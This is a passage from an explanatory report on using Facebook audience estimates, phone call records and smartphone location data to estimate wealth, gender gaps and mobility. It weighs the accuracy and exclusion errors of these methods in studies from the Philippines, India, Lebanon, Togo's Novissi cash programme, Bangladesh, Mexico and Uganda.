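Facebook protects privacy by never reporting a count below 1,000, so a village shown as having 1,000 users may have none. The researchers estimated smaller numbers by subtraction. If Facebook reports 2,200 users in a nearby town and 2,400 in the town and village together, the village has about 200. Facebook rounds both counts to the nearest hundred, so the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 300.

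### Accuracy in the Philippines and India

In their supplement, Fatehkia and colleagues compare models with different inputs:

| Inputs | Variance explained, Philippines | Variance explained, India |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook features only | 61% | 56% |
| Population density and region, without Facebook | 60% | 63% |
| All of the above | 63% | 69% |
| All of the above, plus wealth in nearby surveyed places | 63% | 73% |

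The team estimates that noise in the survey labels would limit even an ideal model to about 85%. By that standard, Facebook data alone did well, even in India, where only 24% of adults used Facebook. But the Facebook data added only 3 points in the Philippines and 6 in India to what density and region already explained. The team also split the places at random for testing, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

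The models' predicted wealth rankings were closest to the true rankings in the poorest and richest tenths of places. The researchers point out that this is partly an artefact, because a model can't rank the poorest place too low or the richest too high.

However, this test excludes places with fewer than 100 users, 8 in the Philippines and 350 in India. These are about 1% of the locations, so they hardly affect overall accuracy, but their average wealth was 1.5 standard deviations below the national average in the Philippines and 0.4 below in India. A welfare agency relying on the model would have no estimate for some of the places that most need help.

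### Why women can look richer than men

Facebook can report women's and men's devices separately, so the team entered the women's figures, then the men's, into the model it had trained on all users. The population density for each village stayed the same. The team had no ground truth to check the results against, because the DHS scores the wealth of households, not individuals.

In the Philippines, 59% of women and 57% of men used Facebook, and the model's predictions were slightly higher for women than for men. The researchers found this plausible because Filipino women hold more than half of professional and managerial jobs. In India, 14% of women and 34% of men used Facebook, and the researchers estimated that only 3% of women used it in the median location. The model's predictions for India were higher for men, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers judged such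 a small gap implausible given how unequal economic opportunities are in India, and suspected that the few women on Facebook were unusually well off.

For example, a district might have 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with each sex split into five equal groups whose wealth scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Both sexes then average 30. If every man uses Facebook but only the richest fifth of women do, male users average 30 and female users 50, so women appear 20 points richer. Even if every woman were 10 points poorer, female users would average 40 and still appear richer than the men.

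The district's average is much more accurate. Its 1,000 male and 200 female users together average 33.3, an error of only 3.3 points, and training on survey labels can remove that error. Suppose iPhone ownership in the five groups, from poorest to richest, is 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 30%. Then 13.3% of the district's users have iPhones, and a model trained on similar districts associates this share with a score of 30. But if an analyst enters the shares for each sex, 10% for men and 30% for women, the model estimates a score below 30 for men and far above 30 for women. Training can't correct this without separate wealth scores for each sex.

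The predictions for India depended heavily on which features the model used. Models based on iPhone use made women look richer than men, especially in India, as Fatehkia, del Villar and colleagues (2022) recall in *Using Facebook advertising data to describe the socio-economic situation of Syrian refugees*. Adding Facebook adoption by sex gave more plausible results, since low adoption among women lowers their predicted wealth. The near-equality between women and men in the full model may therefore come from two errors that partly cancel.

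It is also unclear what a correct estimate would show. Most men and women live in households together, so their average household wealth should be similar even in a very unequal country. A model that predicts household possessions can't show who controls the money, no matter how many women use Facebook. The Philippine estimates are plausible, but that is weak evidence that the method works.

### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

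Lebanon had an estimated 1.5 million Syrian refugees in 2019, and aid agencies were struggling to find the poorest. Only 44% of the families eligible for a cash programme received the cash, an exclusion error of 56%. The 2022 study tested whether Facebook's audience estimates could help, using a United Nations survey of refugees as ground truth.

Facebook had no category for Syrians living abroad, so the researchers counted Arabic speakers whom it classed as living outside their home country. They excluded people from eight Arabic-speaking countries that Facebook listed separately. This gave 720,000 "refugee" users, some of whom could have been Iraqi or Egyptian.

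Across six regions, the share of refugee users with iOS devices explained 90% of the variance in refugee poverty when each region was predicted from the other five. But six regions are very few, and iOS was the best of seven device and connection measures compared on the same regions. It is also unclear how much the figure reveals about refugees, because the iOS share among Lebanese users correlated almost as strongly with refugee poverty (−0.956) as the share among refugee users did (−0.968). The data may mostly distinguish rich regions from poor ones.

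Men outnumbered women by more than two to one among refugee users, while Lebanese users were split roughly evenly by gender. About 18% of refugee users listed a college degree on their profile, compared with 6.3% of non-Lebanese residents in a national survey. Graduates could be even more overrepresented than these figures suggest, because over 60% of users listed no education and some of them may have had degrees.

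Fatehkia and colleagues note that these biases would not affect regional comparisons if they were the same everywhere. Even uniform biases could still distort an estimate for refugee women. The team did not attempt one because it lacked reliable population figures for measuring Facebook adoption, and splitting the users further would have left too few in many places.

Estimates for smaller areas had similar problems. Only 49 of the 770 "cities" in Facebook's system had more than 1,000 refugee users. Across 24 small areas that the team could match to official boundaries, the number of registered refugees did not correlate with the number of users. The location data could also be erratic. Facebook reported 2,400 users within a mile of one point in Beirut and 695,000 within a mile of another point 44 metres away.

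The model also failed to track changes in poverty over time. Between November 2019 and July 2020, the iOS share among refugee users rose from 6.8% to 7.4%, so the 2019 model would have predicted a fall in poverty, but in the refugee survey extreme poverty rose from 55% to 89%. The researchers suggest that cheaper or second-hand iPhones may have raised the share. The model was more reliable for ranking regions, as the correlation between iOS use and poverty across regions was −0.93 in 2020. An agency could still have used the 2019 model to decide which region to help first, but not to judge how much help refugees needed.

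### Moving a model to another city

A country without good surveys might try to use a model built elsewhere. In *Mapping urban socioeconomic inequalities in developing countries through Facebook advertising data*, Piaggesi, Giurgola and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in Atlanta, Bogotá, Santiago and Casablanca. They used up to 35 attributes of Facebook users, including devices, travel, education and marital status, to classify each district as part of the richer or poorer half of its city.

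The table shows the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen richer district above a randomly chosen poorer one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Trained on | Atlanta | Bogotá | Santiago | Casablanca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Bogotá | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Santiago | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Casablanca | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

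Each model worked well in its own city. Models transferred between the three American cities lost some accuracy but remained useful, while those transferred to or from Casablanca were close to worthless. The Casablanca model usually ranked Atlanta's districts the wrong way round. One reason is that the same feature indicated different things in different places. Android use, for example, was associated with poverty in the other cities but with wealth in Casablanca. Similarly, the share of users on 4G had a correlation of 0.57 with refrigerator ownership in the Philippines but almost no correlation with it in India.

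The failure in Casablanca has other possible explanations. The city had only 17 districts, and its labels measured poverty across 15 dimensions such as health and schooling, while those for Atlanta and Santiago measured income. Four cities are too few to show which kinds of places can share a model, but Piaggesi and colleagues show that high accuracy in one city does not guarantee accuracy in another.

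The age of the users counted also affects accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, Giurgola, Piaggesi and colleagues (2021) predicted the actual income or poverty level of each district. Counting only users over 25 raised the variance explained from 2% to 46% in Casablanca and from 43% to 56% in Atlanta. The team appears to have selected features using all the districts before testing, so some of the gain in a city with 17 districts may be due to chance. Still, accuracy improved in all four cities, which suggests that teenagers' phones and profiles are poor predictors of a neighbourhood's wealth.

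### Estimating the digital gender gap

The shortage of women on Facebook makes their wealth harder to measure, but it helps in estimating how many women are online. *Mapping subnational gender gaps in internet and mobile adoption* (Breen, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2025) combined Facebook counts by sex with satellite data and indicators of income and education. The models were trained on DHS surveys that had asked individual men and women about phone ownership and internet use. The survey data covered 525 regions in 33 countries, and the team made estimates for 2,075 regions in 117 countries.

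Breen and colleagues tested the models by holding out one country at a time. The models explained 65–75% of the variance in how many women or men were online or owned a phone, but only 47–49% of the variance in the gap between the sexes. The gap is the ratio of women's adoption to men's, so modest errors in the two rates can change it a lot. If 20% of women and 40% of men in a region use the internet, the ratio is 0.5. Overestimating women's use by 8 points and underestimating men's by 8 points would raise it to 0.88, and a severe gap would look mild. Breen and colleagues predict the ratio directly, but errors in the survey labels distort it in the same way. They also suggest that gaps may depend on social norms, which their features capture poorly.

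Adding Facebook data helped most with women's internet use, raising the variance explained by 40 percentage points. The team estimates that women in these countries were 19% less likely than men to use the internet in 2025. The gap can be much larger in some regions of a country. In Nigeria, women's internet use was 92% of men's in Lagos but 43% in Katsina.

The overall estimate of 19% is larger than GSMA's 12% gap for mobile internet, but the measures differ. Breen and colleagues count any internet use in the past year among people aged 15 to 49, so the disagreement doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

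Estimates of change are much less certain. For the few places with repeated surveys, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.21 to 0.38. The team began collecting regional Facebook counts in April 2024 and reconstructed earlier ones by scaling them to national totals, so a local rise or fall in Facebook use before then would be missing from the data. Younger women may also differ from older ones. *Age-Disaggregated Subnational Patterns of Internet and Mobile Phone Adoption*, a 2026 conference abstract by Chong and Kashyap, says it is unclear whether the gap persists among younger people in these countries.

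### Correcting for missing users

Two newer studies try to model who is missing. *Social Media Data for Population Mapping* (2026) first fills in missing Facebook counts for small areas, then uses census data to estimate what proportion of each district's residents are users. For the United States, *Unified framework for measuring segregation* (2026) uses surveys to estimate how likely people of each sex, age, race, education and income are to use Facebook, then applies these rates to census counts of each group. This is a form of poststratification, which reweights groups to match their known shares of the population. The method also treats Facebook's audience estimates as noisy, with errors that vary by age and sex.

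Such methods could reduce the bias in estimates for women or refugees if surveys and censuses covered those groups well. They would have been hard to apply in Lebanon, where the United Nations stopped registering new Syrian refugees in 2015. They also work only if every group includes some users and those users resemble the group's non-users. In the imaginary district above, no woman from the poorer four-fifths uses Facebook, so an analyst has no users from that group to give more weight.

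## Togo's use of phone records to choose who received cash

In late 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, went beyond mapping wealth and used a score for each phone customer to decide who would receive emergency cash. A poor person with a wrong score could therefore miss out on the cash.

The programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), began in April 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. It first paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, roughly $10 every two weeks. The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household wealth, and the 2011 census had not asked about income or possessions. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed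 for this rural phase, which the government ran with the charity GiveDirectly.

### How the rural phase chose people

The government first used Meta's wealth map to limit the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, it wanted to pay the poorest people who had phones.

To choose recipients, the researchers obtained call detail records from both of Togo's phone operators. These records show who called or texted whom, when and through which tower, but not the content. The operators also supplied records of mobile data use and of mobile money, a service for storing and sending money through a phone account. The researchers used these records to compute about a thousand features for each subscriber, such as how many people they called, how far they moved between towers and how large their mobile money payments were.

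The labels came from a phone survey in September 2020. The team drew phone numbers whose records suggested the owner lived in an eligible canton. About 35% of those numbers led to a full interview, which left 8,915 usable responses. The team reweighted these to adjust for nonresponse.

Measuring consumption properly takes a long in-person interview covering more than 200 items, so the team instead used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from a few easily checked facts. This one used 12 facts about the household's members, possessions and location, and the team had fitted it to an in-person survey of 6,171 households from 2018–19. The phone model was therefore trained to predict the formula's estimates of consumption rather than measured consumption. Across Togo the formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption, but a version built for rural areas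 explained only 17% there.

The phone model, another set of gradient-boosted trees, produced scores that correlated at 0.41 with the formula's estimates. Much of that correlation came from geography, since features recording where people made their calls reached 0.35 on their own.

Registration for the rural phase opened in November 2020. Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered their voter ID and a few other details. Those registered to vote in an eligible canton qualified if the model estimated their consumption at less than $1.25 a day. This cut-off appears in the lead researcher's thesis, Aiken (2024), *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*. The programme then paid recipients by mobile money.

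### Where a poor household could drop out

A household first needed access to a phone and a SIM card. In the 2018–19 survey, 77% of rural households had a phone, but only 50% of rural people (71% of men and 33% of women) owned one. Ownership had probably grown by late 2020.

People who shared a handset could each register with their own SIM card and voter ID. Sharing a SIM card was a bigger problem. Aiken notes that members of a household often share one, while some people use several. Only one person could register with each card, and the log of a shared card combines the activity of everyone who uses it. For example, a poor widow who registered with her son's card would have received a score based mostly on his calls.

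People who rarely used their phones could drop out next, because the model could score only those who had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020. Customers who only received calls had no score, although the World Bank's survey team had treated such customers in Papua New Guinea as probably poor. Normal turnover of SIM cards would have left 3–5% of applicants without a score, but 27% of the cards that people registered had no match in the earlier records. Some applicants may have bought a new card to register, or used a spare one.

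People also had to be on the voter roll, which covered about 87% of adults by the electoral commission's count. Then they had to hear about the programme and register, which required some reading and took four attempts on average. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded.

Finally, the model could misclassify a poor applicant. In the phone survey, it missed 53% of the poorest 29% of subscribers. Among people who had a voter ID and registered successfully, it missed 39%.

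The table combines these rates for 1,000 poor adults in the eligible cantons.

| Stage | Share who pass | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| On the voter roll | 87% | 870 |
| Try to register, which requires a phone and SIM card | 40% | 350 |
| Complete the registration | 72% | 250 |
| Have used the SIM card enough to get a score | 73–97% | 185–245 |
| Score below the cut-off | 61% | 115–150 |

This estimate is rough because most of the rates describe all adults, not poor ones, and the obstacles overlap. The true number could be higher, since people who tried to register were poorer on average than other subscribers, or lower, since poor people are less likely to have phones. But 750 of the 1,000 never complete a registration, while the model excludes 70 to 95, so the model would have to be far worse than it was to exclude as many people as the earlier stages.

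### What the evaluation measured

Aiken and colleagues compared their model with other ways of choosing recipients in two simulations. The first covered the rural phase and used the 8,915 phone survey respondents, with the proxy means test as ground truth. The second covered a hypothetical national programme and used the 2018–19 survey, which had measured consumption directly, but only the 4,171 of its 6,171 households that gave a phone number with recent activity. Both samples therefore left out people without phones. Each simulated programme could cover 29% of its sample, so the exclusion errors below refer to the poorest 29%.

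| How recipients are chosen | Exclusion error, rural phase | Exclusion error, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Register of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
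| Register with a proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

According to the abstract, the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% relative to the geographic options the government considered. These are relative changes in the error rate, which fell from 52% to 50% in the national simulation (4%) and from 67% to 53% in the rural one (21%). The abstract also gives an increase of 9–35% relative to a complete register of households, which Togo did not have. These are rises from 46% and 37% to 50%. In the programme that actually ran, the phone model missed 8 to 14 fewer of every 100 poor phone users than geographic targeting would have, but it still missed more than half.

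The register's advantage is probably overstated, because the team built and tested the national proxy means test on the same survey, whereas tests in real use lose accuracy as they age. On the other hand, the rural result depends on the proxy means test measuring poverty well, which is doubtful because it fits poorly in rural areas. The phone model may have missed more than 53% of the people with the lowest consumption.

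A much simpler rule, paying farm workers first using the occupations already in the voter registry, also did surprisingly well. Its exclusion error was slightly lower than the phone model's nationally but 6 points higher in the rural phase. The rule needs no call records, but it can't distinguish between farm workers.

The model's advantage over geographic targeting also shrank as its data aged. When the team tested a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of poor people the model identified fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as that advantage. In addition, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so the model could not score them from the old records. Togo avoided this problem by running its survey just before the rural phase began.

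### Fairness among phone users, and the people outside the data

The team checked whether the phone model disadvantaged any group defined by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status or number of children. It compared each household's predicted rank with its true rank. It also compared the share of each group that would be paid with the share that was poor. The phone model did not systematically rank households headed by women as richer than they were, and differences between ethnic groups were small. Geographic targeting produced the largest imbalances, which makes sense where ethnic groups live in different regions.

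The audit used the 4,171 households with matched phone numbers, so it could not detect unfairness in who had a phone. If the model found 47% of poor phone owners of either sex, and poor rural people owned phones at the 2018–19 rural rate for their sex, it would find 33% of all poor rural men but only 16% of poor rural women. Access to someone else's handset would narrow this gap, but a model can pass the audit and still reach half as many women as men.

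People without phones seem to be poorer, though less is known about them. In the 2018–19 survey, households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. Some of the second group may have had a phone but refused to share the number. Among households that gave a number, those whose number did not appear in the call records were also poorer, consuming $2.21 compared with $2.59 for the rest. The national simulation therefore left out about a third of households, which were poorer on average than those it kept.

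Still, using phone records did not cause most of this exclusion in Togo. The government chose to pay by mobile money to avoid face-to-face contact during the pandemic, so someone without a phone would have received nothing under any of the rules in the table. Aiken correctly points out that the phone model added only the requirement of some earlier activity on the SIM card, but that requirement was not trivial, since 27% of registrations lacked a match.

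### When households without phones count

A study in Afghanistan shows how much the treatment of people without phones can matter. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023), in *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data*, examined an aid programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province. Villagers had ranked each other's wealth, and officials then checked the nominated households against criteria such as having no working man or no productive assets. The researchers took this list as ground truth and tested whether phone records could reproduce it.

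Of the 2,814 households surveyed, only 535 could be matched to one phone operator's records. Another 1,807 had a phone that did not appear in those records, and 472 had no phone. Among the 535, a model based on phone records missed 58% of the ultra-poor, compared with 51% for an index of possessions and 55% for measured consumption. A method that combined all three missed 45%.

The team then added the households without phones and weighted the sample to match phone ownership in the villages. When the simulation put these households last in line for cash, the model had a 51% chance of ranking a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, barely better than guessing. When it put them first, the chance was 68%, as high as among phone owners alone. Not having a phone was itself a sign of poverty, since 72% of ultra-poor households in these villages had one, compared with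 88% of the rest.

Putting households without phones first has drawbacks. About 16% of households had no phone, but the programme had room for only 5–6%, so officials would have had to draw lots among them and would have paid no phone owners. If the rule became known, people would also have a reason to hide their phones or stop using them.

Bangladesh offers a more complete test, because Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) had records from all four operators in the area and kept households without phones in the sample. Their paper, *Poverty Targeting at Scale*, covers a programme in Cox's Bazar in which GiveDirectly used phone records to choose 22,000 households and gave each about $300. The researchers measured the consumption of some 5,000 households and checked how many of the poorest 21% each selection method would identify.

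| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% |
| Phone model | 32% |
| Community meeting | 26% |
| Random choice | 21% |

The phone model did better than the community meetings but missed 68% of the poorest households. Only 6% of households had no score, so most of these errors came from the model predicting consumption badly, not from missing records. Community meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because neighbours know about hardships that consumption surveys and phone records miss. Judging the meetings by consumption alone may therefore be a little unfair.

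For a programme of this size, with $5 million to spend and 100,000 households to screen, the team estimated that screening would cost $46,600 with the phone model and $177,900 with a proxy means test. The difference is only about $6 for each of the 21,000 recipients. The proxy means test seems well worth taking $6 from a payment of about $235, because it would find 52% of the poorest households, compared with 32% for the phone model.

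Phone targeting can be the better choice when a government must screen many people to make small payments. Aiken and colleagues estimated that in Bangladesh, it does more good than a proxy means test if the budget is below $4 per household screened, or below $15 if the test costs as much as it typically does elsewhere. With data from Togo, the thresholds were $31 and $51, but the Togolese sample leaves out households without a matched phone, which makes phone targeting look better than it is. Of 95 countries with suitable budget data, 66 spend enough on cash assistance for the proxy means test to be the better choice even at the $51 threshold.

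### Lower accuracy where people are alike

These results differ partly because the populations differ. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis to data from four countries. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores on an index of household possessions.

| Country | Who was in the sample | Correlation |
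|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 people nationwide | 0.59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 people nationwide | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 people in the five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 people in rural Balkh | 0.20 |

Four countries are too few to explain their ranking, and the Afghan sample was also the smallest. So the researchers tested the effect of variation in poverty within Togo and Côte d'Ivoire by comparing national samples with urban and rural residents alone. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 for urban residents and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural residents. Accuracy was 20–70% higher in the national samples. People who are all about equally poor are harder to rank, as was also the case with Meta's map in GiveDirectly's Kenyan villages.

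This is consistent with the Togo evaluation's finding that phone targeting brings the greatest benefits in homogeneous populations, because that finding concerns its advantage over other methods. When the researchers restricted the national simulation to rural areas, every method became less accurate, but geographic targeting lost more accuracy than the phone model did. If all the districts are poor, knowing someone's district does little to help an agency judge how poor they are, while data on their phone use still helps somewhat. An agency working in one poor region may therefore have good reason to prefer phone records to a map, but should expect many errors from both.

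The correlations also varied with the type of hardship. In the four countries, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption and from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security, and were close to zero for income. The weak correlations for income are a problem for emergency relief, which often aims to help people who have just lost their income. Novissi's rural phase targeted people who were already poor, but the pandemic may have hit others harder.

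The four-country study covers phone subscribers only, so its correlations don't apply to whole populations. *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, a World Bank article by the same researchers, acknowledges that leaving out people without phones may affect how well programmes reach the poorest. It also urges more caution with homogeneous groups. The World Bank programme that funded the work is supporting 24 low- and middle-income countries, so the choice of population will soon matter in many countries besides Togo.

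### Was there a better option?

Phone targeting should be judged against the alternatives Togo had. In autumn 2020 the government could not send interviewers to every rural household, and the research team had to postpone an in-person survey when infections rose again. The realistic alternatives were to choose recipients by place or occupation, and in the rural simulation all of these missed more poor phone users than the phone model did. Aiken reports that even established methods, such as proxy means tests and community selection, typically miss 35–55% of the intended recipients when a programme aims for the poorest 20%. A phone model also takes only a few weeks to train, while a household survey can take months or years, and a family that needs food now may gain little from better targeting next year.

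The objection is that averages don't show who bears the errors. A person with no phone record can't be ranked, however poor they are, even by a better model. Someone with a record may be unable to contest the result, because the score depends on hundreds of features and no single one explains it. Under a proxy means test, a rejected applicant could show an official that the form wrongly lists a motorcycle, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent complaint about how one's calls are spread between towers. Novissi's privacy rules, though sensible, made contesting a result harder. The government received only a list of qualifying SIM cards, not the scores or call records, so an official could not have explained a refusal by looking at the applicant's data.

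The defence of using phone records seems stronger for Togo in 2020, because the payments were temporary, the need was urgent, and the decision to pay by mobile money had already excluded people without phones. It would be much weaker for a permanent programme with time to visit households. In Bangladesh, researchers who visited households identified far more of the poorest with a short questionnaire than with phone records.

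To reduce the harm, Aiken recommends other ways to register, manual enrolment, and procedures for appeals and complaints. Manual enrolment helps people without phones only if the programme can also pay them some other way. An appeal would need new evidence, such as a home visit or a short questionnaire, since recalculating the same score would give the same result. Programmes could also ask applicants for consent before computing a score, and survey people after the payments to find out who was left out and why. Novissi's researchers could not do such a survey because of the pandemic.

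Combining phone records with survey data is less certain to help. It cut the exclusion error in Afghanistan but brought no substantial improvement in Bangladesh, where the proxy means test was already much more accurate than the phone model. It also loses some of the savings from using phone records. A cheaper approach might be to survey only people whose records are sparse or missing and use phone scores for the rest.

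The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and Article 10 requires the data behind such systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. This requirement does not cover a programme run in Togo for people in Togo. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Its effect will depend largely on how regulators read "intended purpose". If a benefit is meant for all poor residents, data on phone customers alone would be hard to defend, but a developer might argue that the system is intended only to rank the customers.

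## Smartphone location data and the people it does not follow

The towers listed in call records like Togo's also show roughly where customers are. Planners, health agencies and statistical offices use such location data to estimate how many people live in a place, how far they travel and whether they stay home during a lockdown. Much of it now comes from smartphone apps, which record location more precisely than towers do but cover fewer people.

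### From pings to people

The basic record is a ping, the latitude and longitude of one device at one moment. Who appears in the data, and how often, depends on who collects it.

| Source | Who appears | When it records a location |
|---|---|---|
| One app, such as Facebook | Smartphone users of that app who share their location | When the app checks the phone's position |
| Many apps, pooled by a company such as Veraset | People who agreed to share their location with at least one of the apps | When any of those apps sends a ping |
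| A phone operator | The operator's customers, with any kind of phone | When a customer calls, texts or uses data, and only as the position of the tower |

Analysts have to guess where each device's owner lives, usually from where the device is at night. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) assigned each device in one dataset to the Mexican municipality where it appeared most often between midnight and 5 a.m. A night-shift nurse would then count as a resident of the hospital's municipality. Analysts also commonly drop devices with too few records to establish a home, which removes people who rarely use their phones.

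An analyst adds up the homes in each area to get a population count. To measure travel, the analyst compares a device's main location in one period with its main location in the next and counts a change as a trip. The company may alter the totals to protect privacy. Cabrera and colleagues describe how Facebook deletes counts below 10, adds a little random noise and smooths the numbers across neighbouring areas, so a hamlet with eight users can be missing from the data.

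Travel estimates also depend on how often a phone records its location. Suppose two people each spend half the day at home and half at a market in the next district. A phone that records its position at five random moments has a 94% chance of recording both places, but a phone that records only two has a 50% chance, so its owner appears to travel about half as often. Poorer people are more likely to have sparse location records. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that Ugandans who are short of money often prepay for phone service and use it intermittently. Some phone users also switch off GPS to save their battery, or can't charge their phones during power cuts.

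### Two datasets and one Mexican census

Cabrera and colleagues calculated the coverage of Facebook and Veraset data in each of 2,478 Mexican municipalities by comparing data from around March 2020 with that month's census.

Facebook's coverage was between 10 and 100 times higher than Veraset's, even though Veraset's data come from many apps. Most Mexicans use Facebook, while the apps behind Veraset's data can be specialised ones for fitness, translation or weather.

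Uneven coverage distorts comparisons between places, though low coverage alone does not. The researchers measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every municipality has the same coverage and approaches 1 if nearly all the coverage is in one small place. It was 0.12 for Facebook and 0.28 for Veraset. Doubling the coefficient gives the average difference in coverage between the municipalities of two randomly chosen Mexicans, as a share of mean coverage. That difference is about 24% in Facebook's data and 56% in Veraset's.

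Much of the unevenness in Veraset's coverage is related to population size. In the fitted relationship, a municipality with ten times as many residents as another had about 2.2 times the Veraset coverage, but only 1.07 times the Facebook coverage. If an analyst scaled up Veraset's counts with a single national factor, a city of 500,000 would appear to have 22 times as many people as a town of 50,000, instead of 10 times.

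Neighbouring municipalities also tended to have similar coverage. Moran's I, which measures this spatial clustering and is close to zero when there is none, was 0.28 for Facebook and 0.62 for Veraset. If Veraset's coverage in a municipality is one unit below the mean, coverage in the surrounding municipalities averages 0.62 units below it.

Clustering matters because similar errors don't cancel when areas are added together. If ten municipalities of equal size each have a typical error of 20%, and the errors are independent, their total is typically off by about 6%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the total is typically off by 16%. Moran's I is not quite the same as this correlation, so the example is only a rough guide to Mexico. Averaging over larger areas made Meta's wealth map more accurate, but it would improve a population count from Veraset much less.

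To find out why coverage differed, the team trained gradient-boosted trees to predict it from each municipality's characteristics. Veraset's coverage was higher where more people had internet access, mobile phones and cars, and where education and incomes were higher. For Facebook, the most important predictors were population, the number of homes and the shares of children and young adults.

The list for Facebook is less reliable than the one for Veraset. When the team tested the models on parts of the country it had held back, these characteristics explained 65% of the variance in Veraset's coverage but only 11% of the variance in Facebook's. Adding the coverage of nearby municipalities raised the figures to 70% and 18%. Veraset's data are more biased than Facebook's, but the bias is more predictable and may be easier to correct. Using nearby municipalities to correct Facebook's errors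 would also require knowing those municipalities' coverage, which takes a recent census.

Researchers often check location data by confirming that user counts are roughly proportional to population in large regions. Cabrera and colleagues point out that two datasets can pass this check while missing different places and people. Their own test also can't show who is missing within a municipality. Two municipalities with 50% coverage get the same score even if the data omit people at random in one and nearly everyone over 60 in the other.

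### Smartphones and basic phones in Uganda

Unlike a population count, a mobility estimate depends on whether the people tracked move like everyone else. The World Bank's *Can we trust smartphone mobility estimates in low-income countries?* tests this in Uganda, which had about 57 mobile phones and 34 smartphones per 100 people. It uses call detail records from a large operator, treats customers who used mobile data at least once a day on average as smartphone owners, and separates them from the other customers.

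Smartphone and basic phone users travelled along broadly similar routes before the pandemic, but trips to the capital, Kampala, made up 10% of smartphone users' trips and only 4% of basic phone users'. When the lockdown began in 2020, smartphone users cut their travel by at least 40% more than basic phone users did. The study's widely repeated 40% figure describes this difference in response to the lockdown, not a difference in how much the two groups normally travelled.

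Suppose that basic phone users cut their travel by 40% and smartphone users cut theirs by 56%, a reduction 40% larger. If smartphone users are 34% of the population and people without phones behave like basic phone users, travel falls by 45% nationally. Smartphone data would show a fall of 56% and make the lockdown look more effective than it was. An operator's records of both groups would show a fall of about 50%, which is closer but still too high because those records omit people without phones.

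A bias in levels does little harm to estimates of change if users and non-users change by similar amounts. Many analysts assume the harm is small, as Reinhart and Tibshirani argued about the Facebook vaccination survey. In Uganda the two groups changed by different amounts, perhaps because wealthier people could more easily afford to stay home. The researchers tried to make the groups comparable by sampling each customer's locations, since people who use their phones more would otherwise seem to move more. They concede that this correction is imperfect.

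### People without any phone

Evidence about how people without phones move has to come from surveys. *Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries* (Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre, 2025) compares phone users with non-users in three countries. It was written for Flowminder, a foundation that works with mobile phone data. The table shows how many in each group had ever moved to live in another part of their country.

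| Country and survey | Non-users | Phone users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, seven provinces, 2021 | 40.1% | 42.9% | 2.8 points |
| Haiti, 2016–17 | 38.3% | 51.3% | 13.0 points |
| Ghana, 2022 | 34.7% | 50.9% | 16.2 points |

If 70% of Ghanaians used phones, then by the coverage identity, an estimate based only on phone users would be too high by 30% of the 16.2-point gap between users and non-users, or about 5 points.

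Errors can be larger within a country than in its national averages. Hosner and colleagues calculated the bias in five measures of mobility for Ghana's 16 regions and found errors from −1 to +18 percentage points. Across 177 districts, the range was −6 to +31. Some of the wider range is probably due to chance, because the survey had only about 170 respondents per district, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain an error of 31 points. In such a district, a health agency could badly misjudge how many residents are away for part of the year.

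### Unequal traces in ten American cities

In the United States about nine in ten adults own a smartphone, so fewer people are missing from the data altogether, but those who are present contribute very different amounts. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) studied about 2 million smartphone users in the country's ten largest cities during April 2019. In New York, 20% of users produced around 60% of the location points. The Gini coefficient for points per person was 0.54, almost the same as for income in the city (0.55). In Philadelphia, points were distributed more unequally than income.

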